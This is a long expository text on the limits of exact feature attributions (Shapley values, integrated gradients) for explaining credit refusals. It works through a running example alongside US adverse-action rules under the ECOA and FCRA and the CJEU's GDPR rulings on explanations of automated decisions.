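A refused applicant might read a contribution of −40 for card use as advice to use less of the limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that this inference can fail completely, even with exact values. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

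- The contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- If the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to include functions made of straight segments, as neural networks can.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.

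Shapley values and integrated gradients meet the conditions on the method. Now suppose someone wants to know which of two things the model does near the applicant, such as whether its output rises or falls with card use. They may apply any rule they like to the attribution, but nothing else. The theorem limits how often they can be right:

Worst-case accuracy if the output rises + worst-case accuracy if the output falls ≤ 1

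Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof works by constructing models that behave in any desired way near the applicant and differently further away, where the baseline lies. Bending the distant part can produce any attribution at all. Suppose the baseline is 40% card use and three models treat card use as follows, with everything else equal:

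| Points relative to 40% card use | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% | −20 | −40 | −80 |
| At 55% | −30 | −40 | −60 |
| At 60% | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Effect of cutting card use from 60% to 55% | +10 | 0 | −20 |

Card use has an exact contribution of −40 for the applicant in all three models. Yet cutting card use to 55% would help the applicant under model A, make no difference under model B and hurt the applicant under model C.

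A lender can rule out model C by requiring that heavier card use never improve the score. Nair and colleagues recommend such constraints wherever experts expect an input to move the score in only one direction. The theorem as stated doesn't cover models with this constraint, because it assumes the score can rise or fall freely as an input changes. But model B meets the constraint, so the attribution still would not tell the applicant whether a small cut in card use was worthwhile.

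In a linear model, exact attributions that disagree can still describe the same rule. Dividing an input's contribution by the applicant's difference from the baseline gives the input's weight. In the running example, income contributes −20 points when the applicant earns 20 thousand less than the baseline and +10 points when the applicant earns 10 thousand more, so both attributions give a weight of one point per thousand. An applicant can only work this out if the lender discloses the baseline.

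The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and checked whether attributions revealed the effect of moderate changes to an input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simpler local methods, including LIME and slopes, sometimes did much better on tabular data. The SHAP values in these tests were estimates, but the theorem also applies to exact ones.

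They suggest changing the input and running the model again. For ten inputs, and with a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of meaningful effects with no false alarms. A lender with one specific question, such as whether 45% card use would be enough for the applicant, needs only one run.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and a computer has checked the proof. When inputs are correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and place every input above or below every other. They illustrate this with a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio swap places as the top factor in about half of retraining runs. They propose averaging over at least 25 models and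 reporting ties. The result concerns each input's overall importance across many cases, so it doesn't imply that the attribution of one refusal by one fixed model is unstable. However, the reasons given in refusal letters could change after the lender retrains on the same data.

(Caraker and colleagues also summarise the earlier theorem as a proof that its two conditions on the method cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since Shapley values meet both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such values.)

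### Disagreement in practice

Recent studies on credit data find that explanation methods tend to agree on which inputs matter but not on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME had eight inputs in common among their top ten for a credit-risk model, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings describe the model as a whole, and the two methods could disagree more or less about individual applicants.

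*XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on another credit dataset. All three methods gave consistent results for loan duration and amount. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME showed the youngest groups pushing the prediction one way and several of the middle and older groups pushing it the other. KernelSHAP gave the same direction for the youngest groups but showed little effect for the rest. The study recommends presenting such cases as uncertain instead of forcing them into a single explanation. That may be sensible for an analyst, but a lender writing a refusal letter still has to decide whether to list age.

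Repeating the same method can also change the result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and drew a new sample of 100 past cases as the baseline for each run. On one large credit dataset, the leading input for a neural network differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On the smaller German credit dataset, the same input ranked first in about 96% of runs.

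Most of the disagreement on the large dataset probably came from the changing baseline sample, since each sample defines its own exact Shapley values. The dataset's ten inputs can form 1,024 combinations, and the researchers allowed up to that many, so more precise calculation would probably not have removed much of the disagreement. Condensing the past cases into a few typical ones made the results much more stable, but they were often further from those obtained with all the training data as the baseline. A lender can therefore get the same reasons every time from a baseline that represents its applicants poorly.

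In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) estimated eight kinds of Shapley value under identical conditions on five datasets, including two about credit, to isolate the effect of the definition. Two versions that filled in absent inputs without considering the known ones gave similar results. The conditional version gave different results, which reflected correlations in the data more than the model's behaviour. The version that replaced absent inputs with zeros also differed from those that drew on real data.

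The researchers then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but several made the reviewers more confident. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. A reviewer's confidence in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether the lender chose a suitable definition.

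Exact attributions can also differ between models that make identical predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP values from pairs of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. A linear model has to spread a rule like the 40-point penalty across its separate weights, so its exact attribution would differ from that of a tree that contains the rule.

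### One question, one answer

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is not a fault in the methods. In their view, a disagreement between two attributions of the same output reveals something about the model only if both use the same baseline, treat absent inputs the same way and share the other choices that define them. They call dependence on the baseline "the correct behaviour", provided that the person reporting the attribution states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one.

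In the running example, the contributions of −80, −40 and −20 explain why the applicant scored below the average applicant, while those of −10, −30 and +10 explain why the applicant scored below people who only just passed. The two sets are compatible because they use different comparison groups, and someone who wants to know both things needs both sets.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. They then suggest comparing the baselines and the treatment of absent inputs, and finally measuring any approximation error. Only a disagreement that these checks don't explain is a real conflict between methods.

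A lender can therefore remove most of the ambiguity by fixing its choices before it sees any results, which also stops it from picking the most convenient explanation. It might commit to explaining the score, using interventional Shapley values, taking last year's applicants at the pass mark as the baseline and treating each input separately. Anyone with the model and the same data would then calculate −10, −30 and +10 for this applicant.

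Shapley's conditions determine how to divide the gap between an applicant's score and a chosen baseline, but not whether that baseline should be the pass mark or the average applicant's score. That choice depends on what the explanation is for, so it can't be settled by mathematics alone. A law that requires reasons can specify the baseline, leave the choice to the lender, or require a different kind of explanation.

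## Principal reasons in US credit law

US law leaves the choice of baseline largely to the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific. The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways of selecting them, each with its own baseline, and accepts other methods that give similar results. A lender can therefore use an exact attribution to choose its reasons, but it must still describe them accurately in words and add any reasons for the refusal that came from outside the model.

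### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the ECOA in 1974 to prohibit credit discrimination based on sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976, according to the CFPB's rule amendment *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The duty to give reasons also dates from 1976.

The duty applies to "adverse action", which covers more than refusals. The eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the Federal Reserve's nearly identical version of the regulation, defines the term to include closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing a higher limit. The definition excludes an offer of a smaller loan than the applicant asked for, if the applicant accepts it, and changes that affect substantially all accounts of one class.

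Once an application is complete, the creditor has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice can either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, so an applicant who doesn't ask may not learn them. If the notice leaves out the reasons, the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, gives the applicant 60 days to ask for them and the creditor 30 days to answer.

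Under Regulation B, a creditor can't explain a refusal just by referring to its internal standards or by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In the running example, "Your score of 530 was below our pass mark of 560" would be true and would give the immediate cause of the refusal, but it would not comply. The lender has to identify the inputs that led to the low score, which is the purpose of an attribution.

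The CFPB commentary adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons may relate only to factors scored in that system, and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason.
- The creditor must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
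- The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

Only some exact attributions are sure to meet the condition that listed reasons be scored factors. An interventional Shapley value is zero for any input the model ignores, so it cannot put an unscored factor on the list. A conditional Shapley value can be nonzero for such an input, as it was for income after the lender in the running example dropped income from its formula. A letter that listed income on that basis would break the condition, even though the calculation was exact.

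Omitted principal reasons are harder to identify because the commentary does not define "principal". A lender whose model uses three inputs can list all three as reasons. But suppose a larger model has 50 inputs, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 2 points. Even if the lender calculated every contribution exactly, a letter listing four of them would account for only 8 of the 100 points lost.

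### The CFPB circulars and their withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told creditors that the law did not permit them to use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods was no defence.

An appendix to Regulation B contains model refusal letters with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that the checklist satisfies the duty to explain only if the ticked reasons are the real reasons for the refusal. Otherwise, the creditor must change the form or write in the correct reason.

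The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice entitled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave three reasons that applied to every document it withdrew. It now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was cutting back enforcement, so it needed guidance less. And it saw no strong reason to protect people who had relied on the documents, which were generally not binding. The agency also alleged that many of its past interpretations conflicted with the statutes, but it did not include either circular among its examples.

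The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income consumers, counted 67 documents on the list (NCLC, 2025). In comments to members of Congress, it described the action as a mass withdrawal that was not based on the merits of the guidance (NCLC, 2026). The agency itself called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The duty to give reasons survived because the circulars had not created it. They were general statements of policy, and Circular 2023-03 stated that such circulars imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Much of their content repeated rules that remain in force:

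| Point in the circulars | Basis after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and include the principal ones | Regulation B |
| Reasons must accurately describe factors considered or scored | Official commentary |
| Ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough | Official commentary on the forms |
| A complex model is no excuse | The general duty, which has no exception for complex models |
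| Creditors must validate explanations that approximate a model | Only the general requirement of accuracy |
| "Insufficient projected income" probably misdescribes a refusal based on someone's profession | Only the general requirements of accuracy and specificity |

Lenders lost the most guidance on the points in the last two rows. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the text of the regulation, and NCLC advises lawyers on how to use the withdrawn documents in litigation. But a lender that disagrees no longer faces an official interpretation against it. The CFPB also announced that it would give low priority to enforcing withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can enforce the ECOA too, and applicants can sue, as Terry Fischl did.

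A CFPB amendment to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. It concerns discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change section 1002.9, which contains the notice rules, or the commentary on that section. *CFPB Rule Summaries*, from NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, lists the agency's 2026 rulemakings up to July and includes none about refusal notices. NCLC described the duty in the same terms in August 2026.

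### Two methods from 1982

The commentary's two example methods date from 1982, according to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post about machine learning and refusal notices. The Federal Reserve was then responsible for Regulation B, and the CFPB took over the rule almost unchanged in 2011.

Both methods identify the factors on which the applicant "fell furthest below the average score" of a comparison group. One uses applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses all applicants. The commentary does not define "slightly above", so a lender using the first of these groups must decide how wide a band of scores to include.

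These instructions suit a scorecard, in which every factor earns its own points:

Score = points for factor 1 + points for factor 2 + … + points for factor d

The lender calculates the average points for each factor in the comparison group and subtracts them from the applicant's points:

Difference on factor i = applicant's points for factor i − group's average points for factor i

It then lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. When a model only adds up separate effects, this difference is also the exact Shapley value of factor i, if absent inputs take their values from the comparison group. Switching one input changes the score by the same amount in any order, so averaging over the orders doesn't change the result. Creditors that have applied the commentary to scorecards since 1982 have therefore been using exact attributions, probably without calling them that.

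The leading reason for the applicant in the running example is history when the comparison is with all applicants, and card use when it is with applicants at the pass mark. A letter based on either comparison is acceptable under the commentary.

A lender that compares the applicant with a single "average person" may not reproduce either method. Suppose that a scorecard gives 80 points for card use of up to 50% and none above that. Of the applicants at the pass mark, 70% use 40% of their limit and 30% use 60%. Their average is 56 points. But their average card use is 46%, and a person with 46% card use would earn the full 80. If an applicant has 60% card use, and has 60 points fewer for credit history than the group in either comparison, the two approaches rank the factors differently:

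| Comparison | Shortfall for history | Shortfall for card use | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points of the group | 60 | 56 | History |
| Points of a person with average values | 60 | 80 | Card use |

To match the commentary, which specifies average points, a Shapley calculation has to average over everyone in the comparison group instead of using one artificial person.

Nair and colleagues found that lenders commonly compare applicants with an almost perfect borrower. This practice is further from the two methods. With the original one-line formula, suppose the lender's ideal borrower has 20 years of history, no card debt and an income of 200 thousand. The applicant's contributions are then −180 for history, −120 for card use and −170 for income, so a letter with two reasons would list history and income. Yet income has the smallest negative contribution when the applicant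 is compared with all applicants, and it counts in the applicant's favour when the comparison is with those at the pass mark.

That letter would be hard to defend. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but does not define how similar they must be. Since the letter need not contain numbers, it would be reasonable to compare the lists of reasons the methods produce. By that test, the ideal borrower is a poor baseline for this applicant.

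The official example methods can mislead an existing customer. Suppose the applicant already has a credit line with this lender, and card use has risen from 30% to 60% over a few months. The score has fallen from 590 to 530, and the lender closes the line because the score is now below 560. Under one of the two official examples, which compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, history is still the leading reason, although it has not changed. Using the customer's own earlier figures as the baseline would attribute the whole 60-point fall to card use, which better describes what triggered the closure.

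### Models without a separate score for each factor

The 40-point penalty for having both a short history and heavy card use does not fit the 1982 instructions. Card use has no separate score to compare with an average, because part of its effect depends on history.

Machine learning models probably count as credit scoring systems. The Federal Reserve's definition covers any system that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically from key attributes of the applicant, and it does not mention adding up points. But the model must also be statistically sound, and the lender must periodically revalidate it. A model that fails either requirement is legally a "judgmental" system. The reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to factors that the person who made it actually reviewed. This rule is awkward to apply if no person was involved.

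*Innovation spotlight* acknowledged uncertainty about how to apply the example methods to AI models, and left open how accurate explanation methods are and how to describe reasons that depend on one another. The commentary has no official answer to any of these questions. The agency later added a note calling the post incomplete and referring readers to Circular 2022-03, a circular it has since withdrawn.

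Shapley values are a natural way to extend the 1982 methods, because they give the same result whenever a model is additive and also divide joint effects when it is not. Suppose that everyone at the pass mark has 3 years of history, 45% card use and an income of 20 thousand. With the penalty in the model, the applicant scores 490, or 70 points less than they do. Two exact techniques divide the gap as follows:

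| Input | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | −30 | −10 |
| Percentage of card limit used | −50 | −70 |
| Income in thousands | +10 | +10 |
| Total | −70 | −70 |

Integrated gradients assigns the whole penalty to card use because the penalty begins when card use crosses 50% on the line between the two cases. Shapley values split it equally. Both techniques rank card use first and history second, so the lender could send the same letter with either.

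A lender could also list the combination as a reason, such as "short credit history together with high card use". This would describe the penalty more accurately than either input alone. *Innovation spotlight* points out that neither the ECOA nor Regulation B requires any particular list of reasons, so lenders are free to write a reason like this.

### How precise the calculation has to be

A refusal letter lists the factors but doesn't have to include how much each one contributed. It therefore leaves out most of the detail in an exact attribution, and a small error in calculating the contributions often doesn't change the letter.

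Measured against all applicants, the contributions in the running example are −80, −40 and −20. The closest two are 20 points apart, so a sampling method that estimates each contribution with an error of less than 10 points will rank the three inputs correctly, and the applicant will receive the same letter as with an exact method. If two contributions were −41 and −40, errors of one point could reverse their order. An exact calculation would show which was larger, but a difference of one point would hardly matter to the applicant.

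Exact explanations mainly benefit a creditor by removing the need for evidence that estimation errors are too small to change the reasons it gives. The creditor still needs to check that its software works and that its baseline suits its applicants.

The research organisation FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess ran the best-known test of whether explanation tools find the right factors in credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) evaluated tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models of varying complexity. It assessed fidelity (whether the factors a tool identified drove the model's predictions), consistency (whether different tools identified the same factors) and usability (whether the results helped with legal tasks such as writing refusal notices). Some tools reliably identified important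 factors even in complex models, but no tool was best at everything.

The products and models have changed since 2022, so the results are little help in deciding which tool a lender should buy today. Later research has focused more on the choices behind the explanations. For example, Hwang and colleagues found that the leading input can change with the baseline sample, so a lender that drew a new sample for each letter could give the same applicant different principal reasons on different days.

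### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, which is a file from a company that collects information about people, to notify the person affected. The duty therefore applies to landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. The notice must include the name of the company that supplied the report, and the recipient can get a free copy of the file by asking within 60 days.

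These rights depend on where the information came from. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a borrower refused credit after a lender reviews their rental history. If a reporting company supplied the history, the FCRA applies. If the borrower supplied it with the application, the lender has not used a consumer report but must still give reasons under the ECOA.

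The FCRA does not require reasons for the decision, but if a credit score played a part, the notice must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The notice can list up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The statute defines key factors as everything relevant that lowered the score, listed "in the order of their importance" based on how much each affected it.

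An attribution is well suited to producing the FCRA list because it measures each factor's effect on the score, and the lender can sort factors by effect. But those effects depend on which applicants are used as the baseline, and the definition does not specify one. If the baseline is all applicants, the list for the applicant in the running example is history, card use and income. If it is applicants at the pass mark, the list is card use and history, with income left out because it raised the score. Calculating the attribution exactly does not determine which list is right. The choice of baseline matters more under the FCRA than under the ECOA, because a letter that names the correct factors in the wrong order does not meet the FCRA definition.

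A lender may have to explain both a credit bureau's score and its own decision. This can happen when the lender's model uses the bureau's score as an input, along with income and length of employment. The key factors explain the bureau's score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. An exact attribution of the lender's model would show how much the bureau's score contributed, but not why that score was low. The bureau's key factors would not show that a short period of employment was decisive in the lender's model. The commentary therefore states that listing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA.

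Applicants may find the FCRA duty harder to enforce because many courts have concluded that 2003 amendments prevent consumers from suing over the required notices. NCLC reports that the Federal Reserve listed violations of the notice requirement among the most common consumer compliance violations it found in 2022.

### From an input to a reason

A model's inputs often have names that only its developers understand. Lenders commonly link each input, or each group of similar inputs, to a standard phrase called a reason code. Software ranks the inputs' contributions, looks up the phrases for the largest ones and prints them in the letter. In the running example, the input for card use might produce "proportion of card limit used", and the letter need not add that 60% was too high.

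An exact attribution does not guarantee that this last step is done correctly. Circular 2023-03 gives the example of a model that refuses someone because of their profession. The attribution might correctly assign the largest contribution to profession, but the nearest phrase on the sample form is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender may believe that profession matters because it predicts income. Under the circular, the income phrase would still probably fail to meet the duty, because the model scored profession. An applicant who received it might submit evidence of a higher income and see no change in the score.

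A phrase can also be accurate but too broad. Under the commentary on the sample forms, a creditor that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The circular applied the same reasoning to lenders that cut a customer's credit line because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough, and the lender would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop or goods. The circular cited a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit limits because of spending at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

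All of these examples except the one about bank references come from withdrawn guidance, but the argument behind them rests on rules still in force. Creditors do not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so an applicant may be told only the factor's name, and will learn almost nothing if that name is vague.

Engineered inputs make it even harder to give a specific reason. Suppose a model compresses a person's card purchases into a single "spending pattern" number, which contributes −60 points. The −60 may be exact, but "spending pattern" is no more informative than "purchasing history". To find a specific reason, the lender would have to attribute the −60 points to the individual purchases. If hundreds of purchases each contributed a little, the lender would also have to group them into a category a person could recognise, such as spending at pawn shops.

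The way a lender groups its inputs can change which reasons appear in the letter, and it did in a simulated portfolio that Nair and colleagues studied. Merging inputs before ranking them is usually safer than ranking them first and deleting duplicate phrases afterwards. Suppose three measures of late payment contribute −15 each, while history contributes −30 and card use −20. If the lender ranks all five separately, history and card use come first, and a letter with two reasons omits late payment. Merging the three measures gives late payment a total of −45, which puts it first.

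### Refusals that the model does not explain

The commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on their record, it must disclose the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must be the factors that the employee reviewed, which may include factors that the model also scored. For example, if an applicant passes with a score of 580 but an employee refuses the loan because of heavy card use, the letter should list card use, regardless of how much it affected the score.

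To apply these rules, a lender needs a record of which step decided each application. Software that lists the largest negative contributions to the score in every refusal letter would give the wrong reasons whenever a fixed rule or an employee had decided the case. Checking the attributions would not reveal the error, because they would correctly explain the score.

When one application goes to several lenders, a company that arranges credit may send a single notice on behalf of all of them. If the notice includes reasons, it must make clear which reasons each lender relied on. An attribution averaged over the lenders' models would not meet this requirement.

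Some refusals depend on both a score and a person's judgment. Suppose the lender approves scores of 560 or more, refuses those below 500, and has an employee decide the cases in between. The applicant scored 530, and the employee refuses the loan because the applicant recently changed jobs. The commentary then requires reasons from both stages. Card use and history might come from the attribution, and the job change from the employee's notes. The attribution can rank card use against history, but the employee assigned no points to the job change. If there are more than about four candidate reasons, the lender has to decide which were the principal reasons without a common scale for comparing them.

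## Meaningful information under the GDPR

A refused applicant in the European Union can ask for more than the names of the factors behind the decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone decides something important about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this covers the reasons for one person's refusal or only a description of the system. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the disagreement in favour of an individual explanation. The court did not settle how detailed the explanation must be, and it suggested only one method, a counterfactual explanation.

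### The provisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender in the running example, whose computer rejects everyone who scores below 560, therefore needs an exception, which applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented.

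A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The duties to inform people are in other articles:

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When the organisation collects data from the person | Information about the logic of any automated decision and its likely consequences |
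| Article 14 | When the organisation gets the data elsewhere | The same information |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | The same information |
| Article 12 | To all of these | A concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language |

In the running example, Article 13 covers the income, which the applicant wrote on the form, and Article 14 covers the two figures from the credit report. Article 15 lets the applicant ask questions after the refusal.

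Article 15 also gives the applicant access to the data itself, which the CJEU treats as a separate entitlement from information about the logic. The applicant would learn that the lender had used a figure of 60% for card use. If the true figure is 40%, the applicant could identify the error without analysing the model.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued against them later that year. Both sides accepted that organisations owed people some general description of their systems, but they disagreed about whether organisations also owed them a local explanation, such as an account of why a particular applicant scored 530.

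The sceptics pointed out that Recital 71 says people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision, along with human intervention and a chance to challenge it, but Article 22(3) includes the other safeguards and omits the explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. The sceptics therefore argued that the legislators had presumably chosen not to make the explanation binding.

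The sceptics also argued that Article 13 requires the lender to describe the logic when it collects the data, before any decision exists. At that stage it can only say how its system works in general, for example that it scores credit history, card use and income. Article 15 uses the same words, so it presumably requires the same general description. Both articles also refer to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests information about the future.

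Supporters of the right replied that Article 22(3) requires "at least" the safeguards it lists, so the list is open and the recital shows what else belongs on it. They also argued that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when the lender has more information to give, so the same words can require more information than they did on the application form.

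The text alone could support either reading. The omission from Article 22(3) looks deliberate, but the sceptical reading leaves the right to contest a decision with little practical value.

### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU had to decide who owes an explanation before it could say what one must contain. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong.

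SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret, and added that its business customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain, because it had not made a decision. The lender would have to explain the logic of the score but generally would not know it.

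The CJEU closed this gap by holding that a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when its recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks relied on SCHUFA's scores in this way. An agency whose scores have this much influence needs an exception under Article 22 and must answer requests under Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

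The judgment therefore places the duty to explain on the agency, which has the model and is best able to calculate an exact attribution. The agency can say how each entry affected the score, but it may not know the lender's pass mark. In that case it cannot say what would have turned the refusal into an approval, and the person has to combine information from the agency and the lender.

An explanation does not make an automated decision lawful. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only possible basis was a provision permitting the use of scores if the data are demonstrably relevant and the statistical method is scientifically recognised. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. If it was not, SCHUFA had no legal basis for its scoring, however well it explained the results. MediaLaws'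 *The Schufa ruling* notes that the national court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal.

That condition matters for lenders that involve their staff. Suppose the lender in the running example sends scores between 500 and 560 to an employee. If the employee approves many of these applications after looking at other evidence, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). If the employee refuses almost all of them, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the score is still the decision. (Newer EU rules, including the AI Act, also cover some decisions in which a person plays a real part.)

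### A refused telephone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. CK, the customer who was refused a €10-a-month telephone contract, had complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

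In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that this did not allow her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

The ruling became final, but CK still did not receive an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her request for enforcement on the ground that the company had already done enough. Dun & Bradstreet had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to determine exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

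- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

For the applicant in the running example, this would mean the three figures on file, the one-line formula and the values +20, −120 and +30. Anyone with this information could add the three values to the starting 600 and get 530. If the lender used a scorecard with bands, the intervals would matter because they would show how far card use had to fall before the points changed.

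The expert also said that Dun & Bradstreet should provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Vienna court already suspected that the company's favourable account of CK's credit standing did not match the facts. It feared that the right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect information undetected.

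The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people in CK's position must receive a long list of items. One item, "the influence of these parameters and input variables on the calculated rating", describes an attribution well.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU did not rule on each item. Its answer neither requires an attribution nor excludes one.

The court first compared the word for "meaningful" across language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, the Romanian version relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions significant information. The German and English words can refer to both the intelligibility and the value of the information. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

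The court also compared language versions of the word "logic". The Czech version uses a word for "procedure", and the Polish version one for "principles". The court combined the two in its test, under which a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result.

The court settled the dispute over individual explanations in favor of the right's supporters on the main point. It reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to effectively state their point of view or contest it. Relying on Recital 71, the court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. But it based the right on Article 15 instead of adding a safeguard to the list in Article 22(3), so a person obtains this explanation by asking for it.

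Exactness helps most with the "actually applied" part of the test. A stand-in model such as LIME's describes a formula that the lender never used, whereas an exact attribution comes from the model that produced the score. The Vienna court also suspected that the real profiling gave a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK. Under the judgment, the company has to explain any such difference.

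But an explanation must be more than accurate. The court held that a company cannot satisfy its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. Suppose a lender's model consists of 500 decision trees, each of which checks five conditions about an applicant. A complete record of one score would contain 2,500 yes-or-no results. Even if all of them were correct, the applicant would still not know why the lender had refused the loan. A company also cannot avoid its duty by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. The CFPB also took this position in its withdrawn guidance.

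The formula in the running example is a borderline case. The court objected to the "mere communication" of a "complex" formula, but this one has three inputs and fits on one line. A lender that sent it with the pass mark and a sentence on how to use it might well comply. A lender with a simple model can therefore give an explanation that is both complete and intelligible, which is difficult for the lender with 500 trees.

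Readers of the judgment differ on how much detail it requires. The court cited official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria, and need not disclose the full algorithm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) therefore seems to go too far when it summarises the judgment as a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas.

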